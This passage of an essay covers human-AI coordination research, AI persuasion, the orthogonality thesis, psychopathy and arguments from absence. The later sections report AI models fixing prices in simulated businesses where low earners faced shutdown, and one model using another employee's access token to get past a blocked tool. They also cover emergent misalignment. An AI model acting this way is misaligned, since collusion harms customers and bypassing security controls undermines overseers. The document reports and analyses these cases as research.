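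In the full game, an average player scores one-seventh, or 14.3%. A single DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games, scored 11.0%, and a single SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. Two DORAs from separate training runs also scored below average among copies of each other, at 7.5% and 3.2%. When Bakhtin and colleagues started self-play from a network that had learned from human games, the resulting agent scored 36.3% among six SearchBots. SearchBot is a program that imitates people, so these scores are only indirect evidence of how DORA would do among people.

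### Variety in place of people

Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might do much better if agents trained in many different kitchens, because they would then have to learn more general ways of working together. In 2025, Jha and colleagues tested this by training one self-play agent across a huge range of computer-generated kitchens. The agent cooperated well with people it had never played with.

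Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the partners as well. They trained several self-play agents across many kitchens and kept early, half-trained and finished versions of each, so that the final agent would practise with both clumsy and skilled partners. The final agent also had to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner. In a simpler task, where two agents must meet at one of two locations, agents trained with varied locations alone scored about half as much as those trained with varied locations and partners.

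Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play Overcooked with their agent and five rivals. Their agent earned the most on average, and people found it the least frustrating. It had never trained in the two test kitchens, whereas four of the rivals had. Its internal activity carried a rough estimate of its partner's skill. It put its onion where at least one soup would get finished if its partner was weak, and took the quicker option if its partner was strong. Its training used no human play, so the failures of 2019 to 2021 came largely from narrow practice rather than the absence of people.

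Artificial partners still have limits. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, which takes more steps. An agent whose practice partners all pursued the highest score has only seen onion soup made, so it spoils the tomato soup. More practice of the same kind won't help, because the agent can't learn from the game's score that someone might prefer tomatoes. Hanabi also remains difficult. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which tests agents with partners modelled on a large collection of human games, concludes that the field still needs better ways to learn from small amounts of human data.

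### A cat, a dog and a light bulb

Language models have read about all sorts of human conventions, so they might cooperate with strangers more easily. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with very small games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees them a total of 5. She can also signal with a light bulb without losing points, but she and Bob have never agreed on what the light means. Either of them can also end the game and earn a point or less.

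If Bob reads the signal correctly with probability *p* and always guesses, signalling is worth

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10,

which beats the sure 5 points only when *p* is above 75%. Without an agreement, *p* is close to 50% and the signal is worth nothing. Alice should therefore remove the wall.

Many leading models signalled anyway. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that turning the light on would usually mean "cat", while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on = dog" the natural convention. Some models turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, which gave Bob no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played Alice correctly. Newer models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

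GPT-5.2 did even worse when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. It acted as if it shared a convention with its copy, but they had none. When all the models received the same short statement of general principles for coordinating, they did much better and consistently chose the safe option.

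The failures don't show that the models lack knowledge of people. Gemini noted in its reasoning that the choice of signal was arbitrary, but failed to infer correctly how a stranger would interpret the signal. Cat and Dog is also a demanding test, because it removes everything that normally helps two speakers of the same language understand each other.

### Arguing with experts

Models trained on human text are very good at changing people's minds in ordinary language. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, before and after a text chat about it with either an AI system or a human persuader.

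The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, and 5.6 points further than the winners of a persuasion tournament. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had picked the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. In another experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much money for the charity Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

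The AI's advantage seems to have come more from speed than from insight into the listener. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, who had by then had eight more hours of coaching, its advantage fell to 0.0 points. It is still remarkable that the AI equalled some of the world's best debaters without ever having belonged to a community or faced an unfavourable opinion poll.

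In persuasion, two strangers already share a language, so they don't have to settle on an arbitrary code. The model learned that language from the same public it was trying to persuade. DORA learned nothing from people, so it couldn't have argued with anyone. In tasks that involve people, human records or human partners seem very hard to replace. The experiments provide much less evidence about tasks such as proving theorems, where a solver has no partner to misread.

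### Culture as the source of cleverness

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their achievements much more to culture than to individual brainpower. People copy techniques from each other, occasionally improve them by luck or effort, and pass them on. After many generations, a group has tools that none of its members could have invented. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took 129 men into the Canadian Arctic on two well-equipped ships. Inuit families raised children in the region, but everyone on the expedition died because they didn't know how to live there and couldn't work it out in time.

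A 2007 study by Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues provides some experimental support. They gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but much better at social tasks, particularly learning a solution by watching someone else. At that age, the human advantage was mainly in learning from others. The study can't show that this remains true later, since older children also surpass chimpanzees in physical reasoning, helped by schooling and larger brains.

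Some writers extend Henrich's argument to AI. They argue that if intelligence is mostly a stock of tested ideas, a machine on its own could not become brilliant just by thinking hard, because it would have to make all the failed attempts itself. This is a good reason to doubt that a system could master medicine or politics without data from those fields, but it doesn't follow that the data must come from other minds.

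Culture makes up for particular human limits. People die, so they have to pass on what they know, and each can test only so many ideas in a lifetime. A person who tested one new idea every day for 50 years would test about 18,000. A thousand copies of a program that each tested one idea a second, and shared the results, would test as many in 18 seconds. The copies would have something like a culture, but without the variety of outlook that separate people bring. The comparison holds only where results come back in a second, as they do in Go, and not for something like a drug trial, which takes years no matter who runs it.

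### Children without company or language

Raising a child in isolation as an experiment would be unethical, so the evidence comes from children isolated by cruelty or accident. In 1970, social workers in Los Angeles found a 13-year-old girl, known as Genie, whose father had kept her tied up in a bedroom and beaten her for making noise. She later learned many words but never mastered English grammar. Isabelle, whom the sociologist Kingsley Davis described in 1947, spent her first six and a half years shut away with her mother, who could neither hear nor speak. When people found her, she made only croaking sounds, but two years later she had reached a normal level for her age.

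The cases differ in too many ways to show that company made the difference. Genie was twice as old when she was found, had suffered hunger and violence, and may have had a disability from birth. Both girls also had some contact with other people.

Studies of deaf adults who never learned a sign language avoid some of these problems. In Nicaragua, some deaf people grew up in loving, hearing families and communicated with gestures of their own, called homesigns. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) found that such adults, who held jobs and used money, could match sets of up to three objects exactly but matched larger sets only approximately. They had company, intelligence and a use for numbers, but they had no list of counting words, which other people learn as part of their language, and none of them had invented one.

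A more hopeful example also comes from Nicaragua, where schools in Managua brought deaf children together from the late 1970s on. The children created a new language that no adult had taught them, and younger pupils made it richer. So a group can produce something that isolated individuals apparently can't, even if nobody in the group already has it.

These findings support Henrich's claim about how much human ability depends on other people, but they don't transfer easily to machines. A human brain develops on a schedule, and a child who misses language in the early years may never fully recover, whereas developers can train a network on anything at any time. A programmer can also give a machine an exact way to count in one line of code, though the programmer learned it from other people.

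### Societies inside and between machines

Capable reasoning may need something like an exchange between minds, even within a single system. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Junsol Kim and colleagues examined models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1. They found that this writing often resembles a conversation, with a proposed answer in one passage, an objection in another, and a reconciliation of the two in a third. This pattern was much more common than in comparable models not trained to reason this way, and it accounted for part of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy. When Kim and colleagues rewarded a basic model only for correct answers, its reasoning also became more conversational.

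The base model had already learned from human text, which is full of arguments, so the training may have strengthened a habit that came from people. Other minds can also catch errors that a debate within one model may miss, because all the voices in that debate come from the same network and can share the same errors. KataGo's copies, for example, shared a blind spot for large rings of stones.

Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) studied groups made up only of AI agents. Language models met in random pairs and each chose a name from a list, with a reward if the names matched. Although each agent remembered only its own last few meetings, groups of up to 200 settled on a single name. Agents that fail at a one-off game with a stranger can therefore develop a convention if they meet repeatedly and learn the result each time. Groups also tended towards particular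 names even when individual agents showed no preference at the start, and a small minority that kept choosing a different name could sometimes overturn an established one.

Building up knowledge is much harder than agreeing on a name. A study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, found little sign that its agents did so. According to Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou, the agents posted a great deal but hardly adapted to one another, and no lasting leaders or shared positions emerged. They attribute this to the lack of a shared memory, which a developer could add. People set up Moltbook's agents and could tell them what to post, so it was never purely a society of machines. All of these agents had also learned from human writing. They show what AI systems can do with what people have given them, but nobody has yet seen language models build a culture from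 nothing.

### A power without rivals

Other agents might also matter because their opposition holds a system together, as Wolf Tivy argues in Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*. Tivy thinks that a singleton, a single agent that controls the whole world, would fall apart. Many people who worry about AI expect a sufficiently advanced system to become one.

Tivy starts from the premise that minds and states act as one only while they face resistance from outside. A world-controlling system would need specialised parts, as a government needs an army and a treasury. It would also have to settle some questions by trying out rival ways of organising production, each with its own resources and supporters. Even if every part had the same ultimate values, each would have practical reasons to want more power. Tivy expects that, with no external enemy to unite them, the parts would compete and eventually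 fight, and the original system's values would disappear in the struggle. He adds that results such as Löb's theorem seem to prevent any reasoning system from fully modelling its own consequences, so an agent could never prove that all its parts would stay loyal.

Hayler and colleagues' result with GPT-5.2 gives the argument a little support, since being identical didn't enable two copies to coordinate. But one shared set of principles largely solved that problem for several different models, without a common enemy. Ordinary computer systems also keep a few copies of a database in agreement by having them vote on each change. The theorems limit what a system can prove about itself, but people run reliable organisations without such proofs. Tivy's evidence comes from human minds and governments, whose parts can't inspect or copy one another.

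Even if Tivy is right, his conclusion is about unity, not intelligence. If a superhuman system broke into warring factions, the result would be several highly capable systems with one another as rivals. Tivy expects advanced AI to cause human extinction if it works, so on his view the lack of an outside opponent would not protect anyone in the meantime.

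## Whether understanding others brings regard for them

An AI system that persuades people or cooperates well with them must be able to work out what they believe, want and will do. It is a separate question whether the system must also have regard for them, which means giving weight to their interests for their own sake.

Suppose a man is selling a car and knows that its brakes are failing. If he keeps quiet, he gains £1,000 and the buyer can expect to lose the equivalent of £5,000 in repairs and injuries. If he counts each pound she loses as *w* pounds of his own, keeping quiet is worth

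1,000 − 5,000*w*

to him, so he does it whenever *w* is below 0.2. Learning more about the buyer may change the 5,000, for instance if he finds out that she drives on mountain roads. It need not change *w*. A sadist, whose *w* is negative, has as much use for an accurate estimate of her suffering as a friend does.

Good behaviour is weak evidence of regard for others when bad behaviour would hurt the agent's own interests. A seller with a *w* of 0 will still mention the brakes if he expects the buyer to sue him for staying silent.

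### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A method for finding good plans needs a goal to rank them by, but almost any goal will do. The same route planner can help an ambulance driver reach a hospital and help a criminal choose where to ambush the ambulance.

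Beliefs don't seem to supply the goal either. David Hume held that no belief moves anyone to act without a desire, not even a belief about what it would be good to do. Bostrom draws support from Hume but doesn't rely on him, because even if some moral beliefs motivate on their own, a stronger desire could override them, or a highly intelligent system might never acquire them. Such a system might also have nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

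The thesis is worded "more or less any" because there are exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a highly intelligent system with an urgent desire to become less intelligent might not stay that way for long.

Bostrom's claim is about logical possibility, and he notes that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might still be hard in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for inferring from his claim that hostile AI is likely. The criticism is fair because a possible outcome can still be very unlikely, like a royal flush, which turns up about once in 650,000 poker deals.

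Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI that only wanted to count the grains of sand on an island than one with human-like values. This is much less obvious now that the most capable systems begin by learning from human writing, which is full of human values.

### Whether reason supplies the motive

Moral rationalists think that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover how it ought to treat others and would be moved to act accordingly. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, attribute a view of this kind to Kant. Thomas Nagel argued for a similar view in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Suppose a stranger is standing on a woman's sore foot. She wants him to move, and she also thinks he has a reason to. If the reason is that such pain is bad, whoever feels it, then she has the same reason to keep off other people's feet. She could deny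 this only by claiming that her pain matters more just because it is hers.

This argument is strong against someone who already thinks that her pain gives other people reasons, but much weaker against an agent that makes no such claim. For example, a system whose goal is to count sand need not think that anyone else has a reason to help it.

A rationalist could answer that such a system would be missing something true. Bostrom replies with an example from Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, including scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays. Similarly, a system could fail to recognize moral facts, if there are any, and still be good at nearly everything else. A rationalist who counts moral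 questions among the problems an intelligent system must solve can say that it does badly at those, but it could still design a bridge or defraud a pensioner.

### Goals that develop with intelligence

Another objection is that real agents develop intelligence and goals together. Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, takes animals as the model for general intelligence, since their perception, thought, behaviour and drives such as hunger and curiosity evolved together. He argues that an agent without curiosity or a sense of self-preservation could not succeed in a complex and dangerous world, and that an agent's values would emerge and change as it learned from that world. If he is right, nobody can first build an intelligent system and then give it an arbitrary goal.

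This is a good reason to expect some combinations of goals and intelligence to be far more common than others, but it gives no particular reason to expect kindness. Minai lists dominance-seeking among the drives that grow out of self-preservation. He also thinks any agent able to cope with a dangerous world will be able to deceive and do harm. Regard for others presumably helped our ancestors because they relied on one another for food and childcare. Octopuses, which are clever but mostly solitary, sometimes eat each other. Minai thinks the most we can expect from advanced AI is behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, as we expect from well-behaved people and trained animals.

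### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon examine an argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Its first premise is that such AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. They think the first premise is about general intelligence, of the kind people have, and the second only about instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

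Müller and Cannon's main example is a game-playing program. As long as it considers only moves on the board, it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the wider world and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. People who think about the wider world can also ask whether winning matters, as an adult does when she lets a child win. Müller and Cannon list some thoughts that the usual argument allows the program, such as that robbing a bank would pay for a bribe, and others that it seems to exclude, such as that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find the line between the two lists arbitrary.

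The line is less arbitrary than it looks, because the program could have every thought on both lists. One of the excluded thoughts is that stabbing the opponent would hurt her "and should thus be avoided". A capable program would know that stabbing her would hurt her, since this helps to predict what she will do, and it could also know that people think such acts should be avoided. In terms of the car sale, it knows the 5,000 but its *w* is 0.

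Thinking about its own goal would not necessarily lead the program to change it, either. It would need a standard to judge the goal by, and the standard it already has is that goal. Bostrom argues that agents usually have a reason to keep their final goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has that goal later. A mother offered a pill that would make her happily indifferent to her children can understand the offer perfectly and still refuse it. Bostrom allows exceptions. For example, an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others would make deals with it. Dealing with other agents could therefore produce something like regard, but only if those agents could check that the change was genuine.

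Müller and Cannon point out that people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. People usually do this because an old goal conflicts with something else they care about, and a system with a single goal would have no such conflict. Reflection could also lead a superintelligence to an unwelcome conclusion. Müller and Cannon think it might accept some existing arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate this view themselves.

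They also consider a system that knows what is right but isn't moved by it, and ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous at all. But a system can lack moral motivation and still have many other motivations. They accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. Their argument shows that a chess program's single-mindedness is poor evidence about a system that can think about anything, but it doesn't show that such a system would care about people.

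### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is the closest human example of understanding without regard. Researchers usually measure it with Robert Hare's checklist, which rates people from 0 to 2 on each of 20 traits, such as conning others and lack of remorse. North American researchers commonly use 30 points out of 40 as the cutoff for psychopathy.

James Blair and colleagues (1996) gave 25 psychopathic offenders and 25 other prisoners short stories in which characters lied, joked or bluffed, and asked why the characters had said what they said. The two groups did equally well. In 1997, Blair and colleagues showed slides to 18 psychopathic and 18 other prisoners and measured changes in how well their skin conducted electricity, a sign of arousal. The psychopathic men reacted less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening pictures. This is the pattern to expect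 if other people's suffering affects psychopathic men less, though arousal isn't the same as concern.

Psychopathic people's understanding of others may not be entirely normal. Lindsey Drayton and colleagues (2018) asked 106 male prisoners to count dots in pictures of a room. Some pictures included a figure who could see only some of the dots. Such a figure usually slows people down even when they only have to report how many dots they see themselves, but it slowed the more psychopathic men less. When asked how many dots the figure could see, these men did as well as the others. Apparently they could take another person's point of view when they needed to, but were less likely to do it automatically.

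#### Moral and conventional rules

Even young children say that hitting a classmate would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, while wearing pyjamas to school would then be fine. Psychologists call this the distinction between moral and conventional rules. In 1995, Blair found that ten psychopathic patients in secure hospitals drew it much less clearly than ten other patients, and were less likely to mention the victim's welfare. The psychopathic patients said that both kinds of act would be wrong even with permission, and Blair suggested that they were trying to make a good impression in the hope of release.

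Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) gave 109 offenders a list of acts and told them how many counted as moral wrongs, so that condemning every act would not help. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he told the moral wrongs from the other acts, but some parts of the score did, and so did his IQ.

Some philosophers, called motivational internalists, think nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being at least slightly moved to avoid it. They can argue that a psychopath knows only which acts other people call wrong. The tests can't rule this out, but whether it is true makes little difference to capability, because knowing what other people call wrong is enough to predict and manipulate them.

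More intelligent people are, on average, only slightly less psychopathic. Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues (2019) combined many earlier studies and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and total psychopathy score, so differences in one account for only about 0.5% of the variation in the other.

These findings show that people can understand others well while having very little regard for them. But only around 1% of adults score as psychopaths, which suggests that human biology and upbringing usually produce both understanding and regard. An AI system has no human biology and knows human upbringing mainly from descriptions.

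### Price-fixing in a simulated business

Some AI models have stated that an act was wrong and then done it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a competitive version of the company's vending-machine simulation, in which the models could email each other. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the instructions said only the most profitable agents would continue operating after a year and the others would be shut down. In one run, Claude Fable 5 wrote that fixing prices with competitors was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in that run, it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization", with "plausible deniability". On two other occasions, it called a plan collusion and carried it out.

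Fable 5 was the only model that proposed price-fixing in the five competitive runs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. Andon Labs then ran 24 more business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, though the share of its emails that proposed coordination was more than twice as high too.

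The result is harder to interpret because the customers who paid the higher prices were simulated. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A considerate person might also cheat imaginary customers, but the model had written that price-fixing would be wrong even in a simulation, so it broke its own standard. The case shows that a model can state a moral rule correctly and still break it, but not how this model would treat real customers.

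Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs pressed it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depended on how easily others could detect an act, not on how much harm it would do. If so, its reason for refusing would be closer to the seller's fear of being sued than to regard for the buyer, but we can't tell from a refusal in one kind of test.

Anthropic reports a similar case that involved no competitors. Mythos 5, which runs on the same neural network as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, was working as a programmer in an automated test. The usual tool for submitting code was blocked for security reasons. The model found another employee's access token, wrote in its reasoning that using it would be "ethically questionable", and then used it to submit the code. Anthropic's study of the model's internal activity indicates that it represents such acts as transgressions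 while it commits them. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation here, as it was for much of Mythos 5's recklessness in the hacking exercises.

A later model behaved in much the same way. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed minimum prices and dividing up products. It also broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, a Chinese model.

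Capability alone can't explain these differences. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 didn't share earlier Claude models' habit of lying about refunds and engaged in price-fixing less often than they did. Fable 5's methods also didn't make it the best trader, since it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the competitive runs.

### Regard learned from human text

To predict human writing, a model must be able to continue both a nurse's notes and a swindler's letters. It therefore learns how people behave both when they care about others and when they don't. How much of either behavior it adopts seems to depend on which text is most common in its training data and on its later training.

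In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small language models from scratch and varied how much of the training text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate at which the models chose harmful options in test scenarios from 45% to 9%, and some of the effect remained after further training. Training text can therefore make a model behave more considerately, although these tests did not require the model to give anything up.

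Such behaviour can also be fragile. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave people. The original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the apparent intention mattered more than the code.

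A modest amount of training on insecure code changed how GPT-4o treated people without teaching it anything new about them. This supports the orthogonality thesis in a practical form, since the model's apparent goals changed without its understanding changing first. It also suggests that considerate behaviours are connected inside such models, because the effects of training on one kind of betrayal spread to unrelated topics, and the effects of good training might spread in the same way.

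Claude models usually behave considerately in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution that describes the values it should have. In about 1,000 artificial conversations per model, Mythos 5 did at least as well as any earlier Claude model in the comparison on all 15 measures of adherence to the constitution. These conversations are an incomplete guide to what a model does in business, because another Claude model scored them and the neural network being tested also formed the price cartels. Anthropic flagged destructive behaviour in only 1 to 2% of programming sessions. In rare cases, Mythos 5 tried to report suspected fraud to a company's board or to the American financial regulator. Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions when it monitored the later Mythos 5.1.

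None of this shows whether a model gives weight to people's interests for their own sake or has only learned which behaviour its training rewarded. The difference would matter most in situations unlike the training, where the two would lead to different behaviour. Developers can also leave out some of the training. For some of its tests, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of Opus 4.8, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Developers therefore already know how to build a capable model that shows less regard for outsiders.

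## What the absence of past examples shows

Psychopaths are known to understand others while having little regard for them, but there is no known example of a general intelligence that developed without any contact with the world or other minds. Every intelligent animal biologists have studied has a body and lives in a physical world, and most live among others of their kind. Some people conclude that intelligence is impossible without such contact.

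Even if living organisms are the only intelligent agents so far, a living body may not be necessary for intelligence, as Ma and Narayanan note. But an absence can still be good evidence when we would expect to notice the thing if it were there. A man who sees no milk in his fridge has good reason to think he has run out, but he learns almost nothing from the same glance about whether there is a grain of salt on the bottom shelf.

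### How much an absence counts

The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" dates back to at least 1895. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces it to a dispute about boulders in England that didn't match the local rock. Most geologists thought glaciers had carried them there, but Henry Howorth suggested that Danish pirates had used them as anchors. He asked where the ridge of debris was that a huge glacier would have left at its front edge. Thomas Sheppard replied with the slogan, which he credited to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

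Two years later, Bell himself argued from an absence. He denied that the sea had once covered the land in question, because it "should have left traces of itself in innumerable localities" and geologists had found hardly any. His two views were consistent, because a sea over a whole country would leave too many traces for people to easily miss.

Brewer explains that the philosopher Elliott Sober later put this reasoning in terms of probability. If a hypothesis made us very likely to find something, failing to find it is strong evidence against the hypothesis. If finding it was always unlikely, the failure still counts against the hypothesis, but so little that following the slogan does no harm.

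Let *q* be the chance that we would have seen no example by now if ungrounded intelligence is possible. If it is impossible, the chance of seeing no example is 100%. Bayes' rule then gives

P(possible | no example) = P(possible) × *q* / (P(possible) × *q* + P(impossible)).

Suppose someone starts out undecided, at 50%. If *q* is 98%, the updated probability is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.5), or about 49.5%, so the absence of examples barely changes it. If people had searched so thoroughly that they would have missed such minds only 20% of the time, the updated probability would be 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%.

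| Chance of seeing no example if such minds are possible (*q*) | Result when starting at 50% | Result when starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 49.5% | 89.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 81.8% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 64.3% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

People can easily underestimate *q*. The fossils of the coelacanth, a large fish, stop in the Cretaceous period, which ended 66 million years ago. Palaeontologists thought it was extinct until someone caught a live one near South Africa in 1938. They had overestimated the chance that surviving coelacanths would leave fossils they would find.

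### Why evolution is a poor search

Natural selection keeps only organisms that survive and reproduce. A creature that could prove theorems but had no senses would be unable to find food or notice a predator, so it would leave no descendants. Evolution would therefore fail to produce a lineage of such creatures whether or not a creature without senses could think, which makes *q* close to 100%. This holds despite the number of creatures that have lived on Earth, which Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, put between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup>, citing a very rough estimate.

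Sober discusses a similar case from the physicist Arthur Eddington. Suppose someone pulls 50 fish out of a lake and every one is more than ten inches long. If the net can catch fish of any size, and only half the fish in the lake are that long, the chance of such a catch is 0.5<sup>50</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>15</sup>. With such a net, the catch would be overwhelming evidence that the lake contains few small fish. But if small fish slip through the holes, the net will bring up only long ones whatever the lake contains, so the catch is no evidence about how many small fish there are. Casting the same net again wouldn't help. This is called a selection effect, and natural selection produces one by removing creatures that can't stay alive.

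Evolution wasn't a search for intelligence, even among animals with bodies. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a better brain can use more energy and take longer to mature, so a cleverer animal may leave fewer offspring. In a very dangerous place, an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. Much of natural selection has also acted on other traits, such as immune defenses and parasites' ability to overcome them.

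Engineers have often built things that evolution didn't. No animal has flown faster than sound, but that was a poor reason to think an aircraft couldn't. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible before people managed it, and that intelligent animals likewise show that intelligence is possible. But the absence of a natural example is only weak evidence that something is impossible.

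A fairer search would rerun evolution on a computer and select only for reasoning, in an abstract world where organisms don't need to eat. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating the world's nervous systems over a billion years would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second if the run lasted one year. The fastest computer at the time could perform 10<sup>16</sup>. They thought shortcuts could reduce this requirement by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup>, or perhaps 10<sup>25</sup>, but had no good way to tell which. They also thought it plausible that an artificial environment would work better than one resembling nature. Nobody has run a search on this scale, so we don't know whether they are right.

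### A hundred species

Someone might reply that so many examples must count for something. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases, the rule of succession. If all *n* cases so far have had some feature, the probability that the next one will have it is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

If biologists listed 100 intelligent species, all with bodies, Laplace's rule of succession would give a probability of 101/102, or about 99%, that the next one has a body too.

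The rule assumes that some unknown share *p* of all cases have the feature, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. For a given *p*, the chance of 100 such cases in a row is *p*<sup>100</sup>, which averages 1/101 over all values of *p*. The average chance of 101 in a row is 1/102. Dividing the second average by the first gives 101/102.

Even taken at face value, this doesn't support the claim that a bodiless intelligence is impossible. The same method gives a probability of 101/202, or one half, that the next 101 species will all have bodies, which makes an exception among them equally likely.

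The rule also assumes that the cases are independent draws from the group we want to predict. Someone who wonders whether all restaurants serve chips will learn little by visiting 100 branches of one burger chain. Intelligent species are like those branches. Chimpanzees and gorillas, for example, inherited their bodies from a common ancestor. Evolution also reuses parts. In *Counting arguments and AI*, the blogger segyges points to hands and feet, which have basically the same bones, and to the proteins for seeing red and green, which are about 96% similar. If shared ancestry makes the 100 species count as only one independent case, the rule gives 2/3 instead of 101/102.

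Finding species that were unrelated to one another would solve only part of the problem, because they would still be a sample of the organisms that evolution produces, not of all possible minds. Similarly, we would learn little about sushi bars from studying 100 unrelated burger restaurants.

Someone who relied on this rule in 1990 would have been 99% sure that the next thing to hold a conversation and pass school examinations would have a body, but language models later did both without one. Whether they are fully general intelligences can be disputed, but they are at least a partial exception to the rule if intelligence is defined by capability. They are still consistent with the claim that intelligence needs some kind of contact, because they learned from human writing.

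### Octopuses

Octopuses are a better test than another ape would be, because they are only distantly related to us. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. They remember things, communicate by sight and use tools. Some carry coconut shell halves across the sea floor and later hide inside them.

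Most octopuses live alone. In most species, the mother dies around the time her eggs hatch, so a young octopus has no parent to learn from. Crows and elephants, which are also clever, usually grow up in families or groups, but the octopus shows that an animal can become a flexible problem-solver with hardly any help from others.

The intelligence of solitary octopuses counts against the claim that all intelligence needs a society, but not against the claim that human-level intelligence does. No octopus has come close to human-level intelligence. Their solitude may be the reason, but so may their short lives, which last only a year or two in many species. Octopuses also don't support the idea of intelligence without a body, since most of their neurons are in their arms.

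People and octopuses aren't fully independent cases either. Shulman and Bostrom note that their wormlike common ancestor already had a nervous system. On their account nervous systems evolved only once, although some biologists now suspect that comb jellies evolved theirs separately. Human, octopus and fly eyes all detect light with proteins of the same family, which the ancestor also had. Some obscure feature of that ancestor may have made intelligence possible in both lines. Two intelligent species from such distant branches are stronger evidence than two species of ape, but weaker evidence than a mind from another planet would be.

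### Who is doing the counting

The people who compile a list of intelligent species have bodies and societies, so the list is certain to include at least one species with both. Shulman and Bostrom describe a related problem. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life, every evolved civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet.

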